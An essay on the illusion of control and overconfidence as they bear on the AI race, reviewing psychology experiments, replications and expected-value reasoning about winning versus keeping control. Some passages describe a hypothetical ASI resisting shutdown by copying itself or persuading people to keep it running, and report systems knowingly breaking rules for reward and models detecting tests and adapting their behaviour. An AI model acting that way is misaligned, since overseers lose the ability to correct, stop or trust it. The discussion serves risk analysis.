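# Illusion of control over powerful AI, and how it combines with overconfidence about winning the race

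## Two separate beliefs: being first and staying in control

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to be the first to build AI so capable that its owner gains a lasting lead over everyone else. Most discussion of it concerns the United States and China, and the few firms in each country that train the most advanced models. The two milestones mentioned most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable than AGI. Some researchers expect ASI to follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research would help build its own successors.

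The idea is well established in American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite these statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and warn of three dangers: a rival may get there first, the rivalry may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Trump's statements address how much winning matters and who will win, but not whether the winner could control the AI it had built.

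Winning means being the first to build AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive lead over rivals. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes how believers in such a lead expect it to happen. Once AI systems do most AI research, they expect the leader's systems to improve faster than anyone else's, until a small lead becomes too large to close. The leader then uses this lead to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Strategists call this position a decisive strategic advantage, and the leader could use it to force every other AI programme to stop. Others dispute that AI would make this possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even with ASI behind them, and other analysts who expect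 espionage to make any lead short-lived.

### What control means

Control is harder to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who write about loss of control at length rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the power to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole. Under this broad definition, people can lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, even if no machine gains control of it.

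A narrower definition of control suits a race better. An actor controls an AI system when it can make the system do what the actor intends, and can correct or stop the system when it does something else. Loss of control means that the owner can no longer correct or stop the system, regardless of who won the race. Two points from Chin and colleagues still apply. Control always belongs to a particular actor, so a company may have firm control over its model while the government that paid for the model has no control over the company. Control also comes in degrees. A chatbot that ignores a request for short answers fails to do what its owner wants in a trivial matter, and the owner can still switch it off.

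An owner might be unable to switch off an ASI because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, shutdown would frustrate almost any aim the system might have. It would therefore have reason to prevent shutdown, and it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Its aims might differ from its owner's because training rewards what a system does, and why the system does it remains largely unknown. None of this is certain, and Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

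### Four kinds of misplaced confidence

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control and, in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. People under this illusion believe that their actions influence an outcome more than they do. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, give the example of someone late for a meeting who keeps pressing the "door close" button of a lift, despite knowing that the building's managers have disconnected it.

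In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three other errors that are all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one's own performance or chance of success is better than it is. For example, professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, but the true figure is nearer 55% (Collins, *Overconfident about overconfidence*). Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. Collins's example is that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. This figure is only suggestive, because a few very bad drivers could pull the average low enough to put most people above it, though no more than half can be above the median. Overprecision is being more certain of one's estimates than their accuracy warrants. When people estimate facts such as the length of the Nile by giving ranges they are 90% sure contain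 the answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

When a firm is confident of winning the race, it is comparing itself with rivals, so the error to look for is overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others. Confidence in staying in control doesn't depend on a comparison with rivals, so the error to look for there is overestimation. Moore and Healy include one's "level of control" among the things people overestimate. Overprecision, or being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, can affect either belief. For example, a firm that puts its chance of keeping control between 97% and 99% is making a claim about how much it knows as well as how good its engineering is.

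The lift button is an imperfect model for AI, though, because the button does nothing, while developers do affect their systems by training, testing and restricting them. Developers are closer to the poker players and sports bettors whom Clark and Wohl discuss, people who overrate a skill they really have. Clark and Wohl would not call that error illusory in the strict sense. According to Moore and Healy, people mostly overrate their control when they have little of it and tend to underrate it when they have a lot, so a developer with excellent methods might trust them too little.

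The belief that one will be first and the belief that one will stay in control are defined separately, but they may share a cause. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026) reports a stable "core overconfidence" that differs from person to person.

### The gamble and the guaranteed share

Both beliefs affect the decision whether to race. People usually judge such a decision by its expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A coin toss for two million dollars has an expected value of one million, but most people would rather have one million for certain, because the first million changes a life more than the second does. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility.

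The same reasoning applies to the gains from AI. Suppose a state can either sign a treaty that guarantees it half the gains or race for all of them with an even chance of winning. If each additional slice of the gains were worth as much as the last, the two options would be equally good. If the value of the gains rises only with their square root, half of them is worth about 71% of the whole, and racing makes sense only if the state's chance of winning is better than 71%. A state that has an even chance but believes it has an 80% chance will reject a treaty it should have accepted, even if the winner is certain to keep control of the AI. The calculation is different for an actor that cares mainly about rank, because it may see little value in half the gains if its rival also gets a share.

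### Four cases

An actor may be first or not, and whoever is first may keep control or lose it. That makes four cases.

| | The winner keeps control | The winner loses control |
|---|---|---|
| The actor is first | Controlled win, worth 1 | Catastrophe from the actor's own system, harm D |
| The rival is first | Safe defeat, worth something between 0 and 1 | Catastrophe from the rival's system, harm D |

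The values follow a model of two competing states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which sets a safe win at 1 and measures every other outcome against it. The value of a safe defeat depends on the size of the winner's advantage. Under winner-takes-all the loser gets nothing, while in a milder rivalry some of the benefits spill over. Loss of control would harm both the developer and its rival, so this harm, D, appears in both rows. D can be greater than 1 because human extinction would be a far larger loss than any strategic victory is a gain. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races instead of pausing. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers and note how uncertain those surveys are.

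The actor wins the race with probability p. If it wins, it keeps control of its system with probability c. If the rival wins, the rival keeps control of its own system with probability r. Confidence in leading supports a high estimate of p, while confidence in control is a high estimate of c. Because c assumes that the actor has won, the size of its lead does not settle how high c is.

A laboratory could know that it has the strongest models in the world but wrongly assume that the shutdown procedure that worked on all its earlier systems will work on the next one. Its staff would be right about p and wrong about c. The reverse could happen at a laboratory whose control methods would have worked on the decisive system, but which never gets to use them because a competitor it thought was a year behind had a stronger model that it hadn't released. People do hold accurate and inaccurate beliefs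 together like this. *Unskilled and optimistic*, a study of competitive bridge players, found that the players knew how good they were relative to others and still predicted better results than they got.

### Different questions, different experts

Much of the public argument about AI is between people who expect it to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring disaster. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sorted published expert statements into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with ASI to overpower all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of ASI, probably leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The replacement doctrine is a looser set of views in which AI takes over much human work without giving anyone control of the world or ending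 civilisation.

The dominance and extinction camps both think that ASI may come soon and that an ASI with hostile or indifferent aims could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to contain it. They disagree about whether someone will find a reliable way to control it in time. The prediction of dominance assumes that the operators keep control, so it describes the left-hand column of the table, which covers what the owner of a controlled ASI would gain. The extinction doctrine concerns whether anyone will be able to control an ASI at all. A strategist can be right that a controlled ASI would decide the contest between great powers without giving any reason to think that anybody will possess one. Believers in replacement reject both camps' premise that the stakes are so extreme.

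Individuals do not always fit a single doctrine. According to Amadori and colleagues, many who chiefly hold the dominance view also see a significant probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10–25%, including catastrophe from deliberate misuse, and has also argued for a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI. The two views are compatible because they are estimates of different quantities, and whether together they justify racing depends on the numbers. The taxonomy is based on selected statements, so it shows which positions exist but not how many experts hold each.

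### What can correct each belief

An outsider with no knowledge of the technology can check firms' confidence in winning by adding up their claimed chances. If three firms each claim a 50% chance of being first, the total is 150%. Only one firm can be first, so the true chances cannot total more than 100%, and they total less if someone else might win or if there might be no winner. At least one firm has therefore overrated its chances, though the sum does not show which, and each may have been reasonable given what it alone knew. The check works only if all three firms mean the same thing by winning.

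No similar check exists for claims about control. If the same three firms each claim a 90% chance of controlling what they build, the total of 270% is not a contradiction, because all three could succeed. All three could also fail, and if they rely on similar methods, they may well succeed or fail together. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Logic provides one limited test of these beliefs, because two things together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) discusses the mistake of judging otherwise, called the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment 85% of participants made it, and in a later replication 58% did. An AI version would be to think it likelier that a particular company will build AGI than that anyone will, or likelier that someone will build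 safe AGI than that someone will build AGI. The paper proposes these comparisons as experiments but has no results for them. The rule also constrains very little here. If p is the chance of winning and c is the chance of keeping control after winning, the chance of both is p times c, which cannot be greater than p for any value of c from 0 to 1.

A related finding from the same review bears more directly on c. In one experiment, people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which happens 48% of the time. The better bet was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which happens 52% of the time. People underrate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If there are many separate ways to lose control of an AI system, each improbable, an actor could overrate c through this error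 alone, even without any illusion about the power of its own actions.

Experience is the other possible corrective, and it too is unevenly spread. AI firms constantly get news about their relative standing. They publish test scores with each new model, outside evaluators rank the models, and customers switch providers. But Rendall and colleagues describe measurements of AI capability as imprecise and frequently off target, and a rival may keep its best system secret. Even good feedback does not guarantee good judgement. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, whose official ratings rise and fall with their results. The players had competed in tournaments for nearly 19 years on average, yet they put their ability 89 points above their ratings. A player who really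 was that much stronger would score about 63% against opponents with the same rating. So an actor that gets frequent feedback may still be quite wrong to believe it is ahead, but others can use that feedback to challenge the belief.

A firm cannot test its control of a system stronger than any before it until that system exists. A firm that has kept control of nine successive models has evidence only about models weaker than the tenth. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, methods that worked before may still work, and small failures give warning, such as the cases Rendall and colleagues cite of systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward. But they also report that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so passing a test may be weaker evidence of control than it seems. They fear complacency too, and compare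 it with the way decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail. On the extinction view, nobody regains control of a superintelligence after losing it, so a firm might learn that its methods have failed only when it is too late to correct them.

### Control over what?

The phrase "illusion of control" already has another meaning in the debate about the AI race. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), an essay in the Cairo Review, uses it only in the title, to refer to Washington's mistaken belief that it controls China's progress. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Triolo argues that these restrictions have cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, blocked cooperation on safety and raised the risk of war over Taiwan, while Chinese firms such as DeepSeek built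 advanced models anyway. The point is contested, and Triolo himself reports the reply of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that commentators had overhyped DeepSeek and that it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

Suppose Triolo is right. A government that overrates its power to hold back a rival will overestimate p, its own chance of being first. Its estimate of c, the chance of staying in control, could still be sound, because chip restrictions don't affect whether an American laboratory can stop its own system. So evidence that export controls work less well than expected is not evidence that developers overrate their control of AI.

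In 2018, the computer scientist Andrew Critch named illusion of control as a hazard for developers judging their own AI systems. He was drafting the report that Critch and Krueger (2020) published as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, which humanity could not stop from transforming the world once someone had deployed it. Critch worried that developers might release such a system without recognising that it was prepotent. With no established science for assessing prepotence, they would have to rely on intuition, which he expected illusion of control to distort. He also listed optimism bias, which could lead developers to think their own systems safer than other people's. That would be overplacement about control, and an actor prone to it will believe that its c is higher than its rival's r.

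A prospective coauthor asked Critch to remove the passage, arguing that academic AI researchers would not know enough cognitive science to follow it. Critch posted it online in December 2024 as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. It contains no data on AI developers. Its discussion of illusion of control relies on Langer's definition and a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 psychology experiments.

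## What the experiments on illusory control show

The research Critch relied on mostly used games of chance. Participants bought lottery tickets, cut cards or pressed buttons. Nothing they did could affect the result, but many acted as though it could. Researchers have since repeated several of these experiments, with mixed success. Some researchers also doubt that experiments on people with no control can predict the errors of people who have some, such as AI developers.

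### Langer's lotteries

Langer suspected that people confuse chance with skill. In a game of skill, players do better if they choose their moves carefully, weigh up the opponent, stick to what they know and put in effort. Her studies tested her prediction that adding choice, competition, familiarity or involvement to a game of pure chance would make people too confident, even though these features don't affect the outcome. To test competition, she had people cut cards against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous, although the opponent's manner had no effect on which card turned up.

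Langer's most famous experiment tested whether people value a lottery ticket more when they choose it themselves. Clark and Wohl describe how she sold office workers $1 tickets in the form of cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card. The experimenter gave another 26 a card matching one that somebody in the first group had picked. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked each worker to name a price for selling the ticket back. Workers who had picked their own card wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

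Another of Langer's lotteries tested the effect of involvement. Each ticket had three numbers. Some participants became more involved by learning theirs one at a time over successive days, while others learned all three on the day they bought the ticket. On the day of the draw, Langer offered everyone the chance to swap their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the more involved participants, 64% kept their original ticket, against 32% of the others. The more involved participants were also more confident that their ticket would win. Refusing the swap was a mistake, because it meant giving up a better chance of a prize. But nearly a third of the less involved group refused too, so something other than involvement must also have led people to keep their tickets.

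Prices and refusals are only indirect evidence of what people believe about their chances. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that a worker who picked a favourite player might like that card more. Workers might also expect to feel worse about selling a winning ticket if they had picked it themselves. Clark and Wohl add that people tend to value things more once they own them. But all the office workers owned their tickets, so ownership alone cannot explain why one group asked for more than four times as much as the other.

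### The button and the light

Other psychologists asked people directly how much control they had. Herbert Jenkins and William Ward published an experiment of this kind in 1965, and Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published a well-known series in 1979. In each round, Alloy and Abramson's students chose whether to press a button, then saw whether a green light came on. Afterwards they estimated how much control they had over the light.

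This design gives control an exact measure. The experimenter sets how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one, and the student's control is the difference:

control = P(light, given a press) − P(light, given no press)

If the light comes on 75% of the time after a press and 25% of the time without one, control is 0.5. If pressing makes no difference to how often the light comes on, control is zero, whether the rate is 75% or 25%. A perfect judge would therefore rate a useless button at zero no matter how often the light came on.

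Most people's ratings of their own control depend on how often they succeed. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* gives the example of someone who presses one of two keys to make happy faces appear on a screen. If a happy face follows 75% of the presses, regardless of the key, people report some control, but if it follows only 25%, they report little or none. Psychologists call this the outcome density effect. It is an error because the ratings should depend only on the difference people's actions make. Ratings also respond to quite small changes in real control, according to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*.

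In two experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants had a stronger illusion of control over a light bulb the more often it lit up. The frequency of the light accounted for about 14% of the variation in their ratings of control in one experiment and 49% in the other. Participants who felt more control also kept going longer once the rewards began to shrink. False beliefs about control can also have physical effects. Clark and Wohl mention a study in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which tends to bring on anxiety. Patients who thought they could reduce the gas with a dial felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing.

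According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, students in Alloy and Abramson's experiments who were not depressed overestimated their control over the light, while mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had none. This finding made the experiments famous and became known as depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see their situation more accurately.

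Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran the task again and did not find depressive realism. According to Tech Explorist, each participant played 40 rounds; for some, the light came on a quarter or three-quarters of the time whatever they did, while others had some real control. *Sadder but wiser?*, an article in Jordan News, reports that even the people who were not depressed showed no illusion of control. Alloy replied that this was not a direct replication, and that the team had recreated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust results. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found the illusion in both depressed and non-depressed participants. So the outcome density effect has a good deal of support, but researchers do not always find it.

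### Where the feeling comes from

Langer attributes the illusion of control to features of a situation that remind people of skill. An AI laboratory has all four features she studied. Its staff choose their methods, compete with other laboratories, know their systems well and work on them for years. These features are misleading in a lottery, where skill makes no difference, but in engineering they usually go with real ability. Their presence in a laboratory is therefore not a sign that its staff are deluded.

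A second explanation concerns how people judge control in everyday life. *Illusions of Control*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, suggests that they use a rule of thumb based on whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and what they did. The rule works for an ordinary light switch but fails when the outcome would have happened anyway. A student who wants a light on, presses a button and sees the light come on has both the intention and an apparent connection, even if the button is not wired to anything. This would explain why frequent success produces a feeling of control, and why the review lists a focus on success among the conditions that favour the illusion.

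Many psychologists have also thought that people believe they have control because it protects their self-esteem. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* gives reasons to doubt that this motive is necessary. Sports fans can believe that they affect their team's results from the stands, and people can come to believe in a fake medicine just by hearing that somebody took it and felt better. The belief about the medicine does not involve the believer's own abilities. Researchers who study how people learn associations therefore treat the illusion of control as one case of a wider tendency to see causes where there are only coincidences.

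Coincidences alone may be enough to produce an illusion of control. Suppose a light comes on at random half the time, and a student presses a button in ten rounds and leaves it alone in ten others. By luck, the light might come on in seven of the rounds with a press and four of the rounds without one. A student who then reports some control is mistaken, but the light did come on more often after a press in those twenty rounds. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports that participants claimed control mostly when accidental patterns like this one linked their actions to the results. In the researchers' simulations, sensitivity to such patterns produced illusions of control without any additional bias in favour of oneself.

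If coincidence in small samples is the main cause of the illusion, people's estimates should improve as they gather more evidence. If people instead rely on intention and success, more evidence may not help, because even thousands of successes could all have happened anyway. Clark and Wohl report that instructions to think analytically reduced the illusion in button-and-light tasks, so people can at least do better when prompted to compare what happens with and without their action.

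### An average over many experiments

*Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (Stefan and David, 2013), a meta-analysis of recent experiments, estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.75. Psychologists would call that moderate to large. If scores are normally distributed, the average person in a condition that encourages the illusion scores higher than about 73% of the people in the comparison group.

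However, the average combines experiments that ask people to rate their control, experiments that ask how confident they are, and experiments that record how much they bet. Stefan and David warn that these measures vary so much that they may not all capture the same phenomenon. An average of published experiments will also be too high if researchers who find no effect tend not to publish. Both problems are reasons to look at attempts to repeat particular experiments, although neither means that the illusion doesn't exist.

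### Attempts to repeat the classic results

Clark and Wohl recount that Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec had early trouble reproducing Langer's effects on confidence and betting with simple coin tosses and dice throws. But when the team talked to participants afterwards, they heard many misunderstandings of chance. They then asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette, and classified most of what the gamblers said about the game as irrational or mistaken. Mistaken beliefs about chance were common, even though Langer's methods had not reliably produced them.

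In 1995 Anton Kühberger and three colleagues reported four experiments that tried to replicate Langer's work and related findings, and wrote that "None of them was successful". They also searched the social psychology and decision theory literature and found no replications of the office lottery in which people chose their tickets, although researchers had constantly cited this single experiment with 53 participants and treated its result as settled for two decades. Their account appears in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

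Economists, who usually pay participants according to their decisions, have had similar difficulties. Filippin and Crosetto (2016) thought economists might have missed the illusion by testing only one form of control, letting participants carry out the random draw themselves. So they also tested letting participants choose the lottery, which psychologists had studied without paying participants according to the result. Neither form of control affected what people chose or how likely they thought they were to win.

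Chodzyńska and Polak (2020), in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, used a procedure based on Langer's third study, with familiar or unfamiliar symbols on the lottery tickets. They could not reproduce her familiarity effect. They did find some illusion of control, which weakened but did not disappear when they told participants the exact odds.

A 1975 finding by Langer and Jane Roth has lasted better. *Heads I win, tails it's chance* reported that people who had an early run of successes in a task of pure chance came to think they had some ability at it. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the study online and preregistered it, recording their methods and planned analysis before they collected the data. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists their attempt as successful, although the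 effect was smaller than they had expected. A second experiment by the same team had mixed results, but participants with more early wins again rated their ability to predict outcomes more highly.

### Seventeen experiments on choice

The most thorough test of Langer's claim about choice is by Klusowski and colleagues, who preregistered 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They expected to confirm the effect. In their first seven experiments, people played lotteries online. In one version, each participant had three of the numbers from one to six and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. Participants who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those who got random numbers rated it at 5.45. In another version, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

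The results did not change when the odds were hard to work out or when nobody could know them. In two further experiments, people either chose one of several identical-looking chocolates or received one at random, and those who chose did not expect to like theirs more. None of the effects in these first nine experiments was statistically significant. They ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, compared with Stefan and David's average of 0.62 on the same scale.

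Klusowski and colleagues checked whether their measures were sensitive enough to detect an effect by running a lottery in which choice sometimes mattered. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, people bet 18 cents whether or not they had chosen their number. When the chances ranged from 10% for one number to 60% for another, people bet 25 cents if they could choose their number and 20 cents if they could not. Participants therefore bet more when choosing gave them real control.

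Four later experiments did find something that looked like Langer's illusion. People saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which contained a prize, and estimated the chance that the prize was in their box. With three boxes, the right answer is about 33%. In one experiment, people who had chosen their box said 35.6% on average, and people whose box the computer had chosen said 32.1%. The difference was real but small, and most participants in both groups gave the correct answer.

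Klusowski and colleagues explain the difference without any illusion of control. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people think the three boxes are equally good, while the other 20 wrongly believe that the middle box has a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If everyone can choose, those 20 will take the middle box and say 50%, raising the group's average to 36.7%. If a computer assigns the boxes at random, only about a third of the 20 will get the middle one, and the average stays at 33.3%. The group seems more confident when people can choose, but choosing hasn't changed anyone's beliefs, because the 20 already thought the middle box was better.

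To test this explanation, the researchers asked some people for their estimates before anyone had selected a box. Between a quarter and a third of them gave unequal estimates, although the instructions said the boxes had equal chances. The researchers then compared each person's highest estimate across the groups. If choosing creates an illusion, that estimate should be higher among people who have just chosen. In one experiment, choosing did not raise the estimate, which averaged 39.9% before selection, 38.4% after people had chosen and 39.7% after the computer had chosen for them. Choosing also did not raise it in the final experiment, where the averages were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%.

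*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated that final experiment with 3,064 people, using a statistical method that can measure support for the absence of an effect. Of the people who chose their box, 22.0% gave unequal estimates, compared with 22.2% of those who had no choice and 20.7% of those who answered before selection. For the first two groups, the data were 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference than if it did. Superstition was a much better predictor of unequal estimates. People who believed in horoscopes, fate or lucky numbers were more likely to give them, as were gamblers with more severe gambling problems.

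Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues have misstated Langer's view. They read Langer as saying that choice is one of several things that can strengthen an almost magical belief that a game involves more than chance. Real lottery players choose family birthdays because those numbers already seem special to them, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think it is less likely to come up. Clark and Wohl have a point about birthdays, but if the belief comes first, taking away people's choice will not remove it.

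The new experiments also leave much of Langer's theory untested. Klusowski and colleagues studied only choice, and they say that competition, familiarity or active involvement might still cause an illusion. Monson and colleagues add that their participants made a single quick decision, and that people who spend longer on a task might react differently. The amounts of money were also tiny. Klusowski and colleagues kept the prize small in their first lotteries because an earlier study had found more evidence of the illusion with a 50-cent stake than with a $5 one. If larger stakes weaken the illusion, that would be mildly reassuring about AI. But Monson and colleagues cite research in which higher stakes did little to reduce other biases, and nobody can extrapolate with much confidence from a $5 stake to decisions about the fate of a company or a country.

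Their explanation suggests a different worry about AI developers. People choose to build powerful AI rather than being assigned to it at random. If those who think it controllable are more willing to build it, developers will be more confident about control than other informed people, even if the work itself never makes anyone overconfident. The same could happen inside a laboratory when a team picks the safety method it already believes in. Klusowski and colleagues cite work by Jordan Tong and others which found that people look too optimistic about the options they choose because they tend to choose the ones they have overestimated. This would not show that developers are wrong, since they may know more than the people who stay away, but it would partly explain their confidence.

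### Errors that can only go one way

*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) points out a more basic problem with nearly all these experiments, which is that they test people in situations where they have little or no control. People with no control can't underestimate how much they have, so any mistake they make has to be an overestimate.

Ordinary carelessness would then look like a bias. Two people might each misjudge their control by 20 percentage points, one upwards and one downwards. If their true control is 50%, they will say 70% and 30%, and the average will be correct. If their true control is zero, one will say 20% and the other will say zero, because the scale goes no lower. The average will be 10%, and the pair will seem to have an illusion of control. If their true control is 100%, the average will be 90%, and they will seem to underestimate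 their control.

Gino and colleagues therefore tested people who had real control as well. Collins (2016) describes how people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People whose clicks never or rarely worked tended to overestimate their control. People whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it, and people whose clicks always worked judged it accurately. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that psychologists had come to believe people generally overestimate it because most studies had involved situations with little control.

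A simple rule illustrates the pattern:

estimate = 0.2 + 0.6 × true control

A person with true control of 0.15 would estimate it at 0.29, and a person with true control of 0.85 would estimate it at 0.71. At 0.5 the estimate is correct. The rule describes someone who starts with a guess of 0.5 and then moves 60% of the way towards the truth. This is reasonable when evidence is unreliable, and the less reliable it is, the closer people should stay to their first guess. The numbers are only an illustration. The rule gives 0.8 when every click worked, but people judged that case correctly, perhaps because a click that never fails leaves little room for doubt.

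The starting guess need not be in the middle, though, and moving it changes the result a lot. Someone who starts from 0.9 and also moves 60% of the way towards the truth follows the rule "estimate = 0.36 + 0.6 × true control".

| True control | Estimate, starting from 0.5 | Estimate, starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
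| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A person who starts out expecting their control to be 0.9 overestimates it whenever it is really below 0.9. So the finding that people underestimate high control may not apply to people who start with high expectations. An AI developer whose earlier systems have all stayed under control might well have such expectations.

### Who handled the data

In 2023, researchers alleged that four other papers by Francesca Gino, a coauthor of the 2011 paper, contained fabricated data, which she denies. Her coauthors have since used the website Many Co-Authors to record who collected and kept the data for their joint work. Don Moore stated there in April 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files for the 2011 paper. He said he had never had access to the raw data from any of its three studies and was not sure whether the data needed to reproduce the published results were available.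 Zachariah Sharek, the third author, provided no information.

Moore also reported a direct, preregistered replication of the paper's second study, with results that "largely replicate" the original ones. He has made the data, code and write-up public for others to check. The replication provides considerably better support than the original data now can, but it covers only one of the three studies, and "largely" implies that some results did not match.

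The claim that people overestimate their control when it is low and underestimate it when it is high is reasonably well supported even without Gino and colleagues' 2011 data. An earlier dissertation by Cobbs compared depressed and non-depressed people on button-and-light tasks and found the same pattern. Participants seemed to base their estimates on how often the light came on, and their error was most like an illusion of control when the light came on often and the button did little. Alloy and Abramson's non-depressed students also underestimated their control when they controlled an outcome they did not want. Moore and Healy's wider work on overconfidence fits the pattern too.

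### What this predicts about AI

These results apply to AI only if people make similar mistakes when they judge c, the winner's chance of keeping control of one particular system. In the experiments, control meant the difference that a person's actions made over many rounds, and no participant had to judge anything like c.

The outcome density effect applies most directly to AI. Suppose a model behaves well in 99% of its conversations and its developer credits a particular safeguard. If the model would behave equally well without the safeguard, the developer is in the same position as the student whose light comes on whether or not they press the button. The developer can test the safeguard by switching it off and comparing the results. When that would be dangerous, the developer, like a student who presses the button in every round, never sees what would happen otherwise. Good behaviour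 also doesn't establish control, because a model that does what its owner wants 99% of the time might still resist correction in the remaining 1%.

Whether developers overrate c as a whole depends on its true value. If they start from a guess of 0.5 and the true value is 0.15, the rule predicts that they will put it at 0.29, making them almost twice as confident as they should be. If the true value is 0.85, they will put it at 0.71 and worry too much. A higher starting guess widens the range in which they are overconfident, but they still overrate their control only if it is lower than that guess. Someone who thinks that no known method could control an ASI will therefore expect developers to be overconfident, while someone who thinks that present methods will keep working may expect them to be too cautious. Both can cite the same experiments, so a critic who argues from the illusion of control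 that developers are overconfident first has to show by other means that their control is low, which the other side disputes.

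## Illusory control among traders, managers and nuclear decision-makers

Most people in those experiments had little to lose and no skill that could have helped them. AI developers have years of training, a great deal of money at stake and some real influence over what they build. Drivers are a little more like AI developers, since careful driving does prevent accidents. In 1993 Frank McKenna asked 99 university staff and students how likely they were to have a road accident compared with other drivers, on a scale from −5 (much less likely) to +5 (much more likely). David Foulke (2014), writing for the investment firm Alpha Architect, reports average answers of −1.41 when people imagined themselves driving and 0.01 when they imagined themselves as passengers.

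Any one of them may have been right, because a good driver is safer at the wheel than as a passenger. But as a group they had no obvious reason to think they drove better than average. AI developers who reasoned the same way would put c above r, as Critch feared.

### Traders and a chart that ignored them

Professional traders are experts who work with high stakes and soon find out whether they were right. In *Trading on illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) gave 107 people in four organisations a computer task designed to measure illusion of control. According to Foulke, the organisations were London investment banks, and the participants were 52 traders, 40 trader-managers and 15 senior managers.

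De Palma (2007) reposted a Bloomberg column by Mark Gilbert in *Illusion of Control* that describes one of the tests. A line on a chart started at zero and moved up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told the traders that pressing Z, X or C might affect the line, and afterwards asked them how much influence they had had. The keys did nothing. Some traders realised the line's course was fixed in advance, while others were convinced they had been in full control.

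Traders who were more prone to the illusion of control tended to earn less and get lower performance ratings from their managers. Gilbert quotes the researchers as also linking the illusion to lower desk profits.

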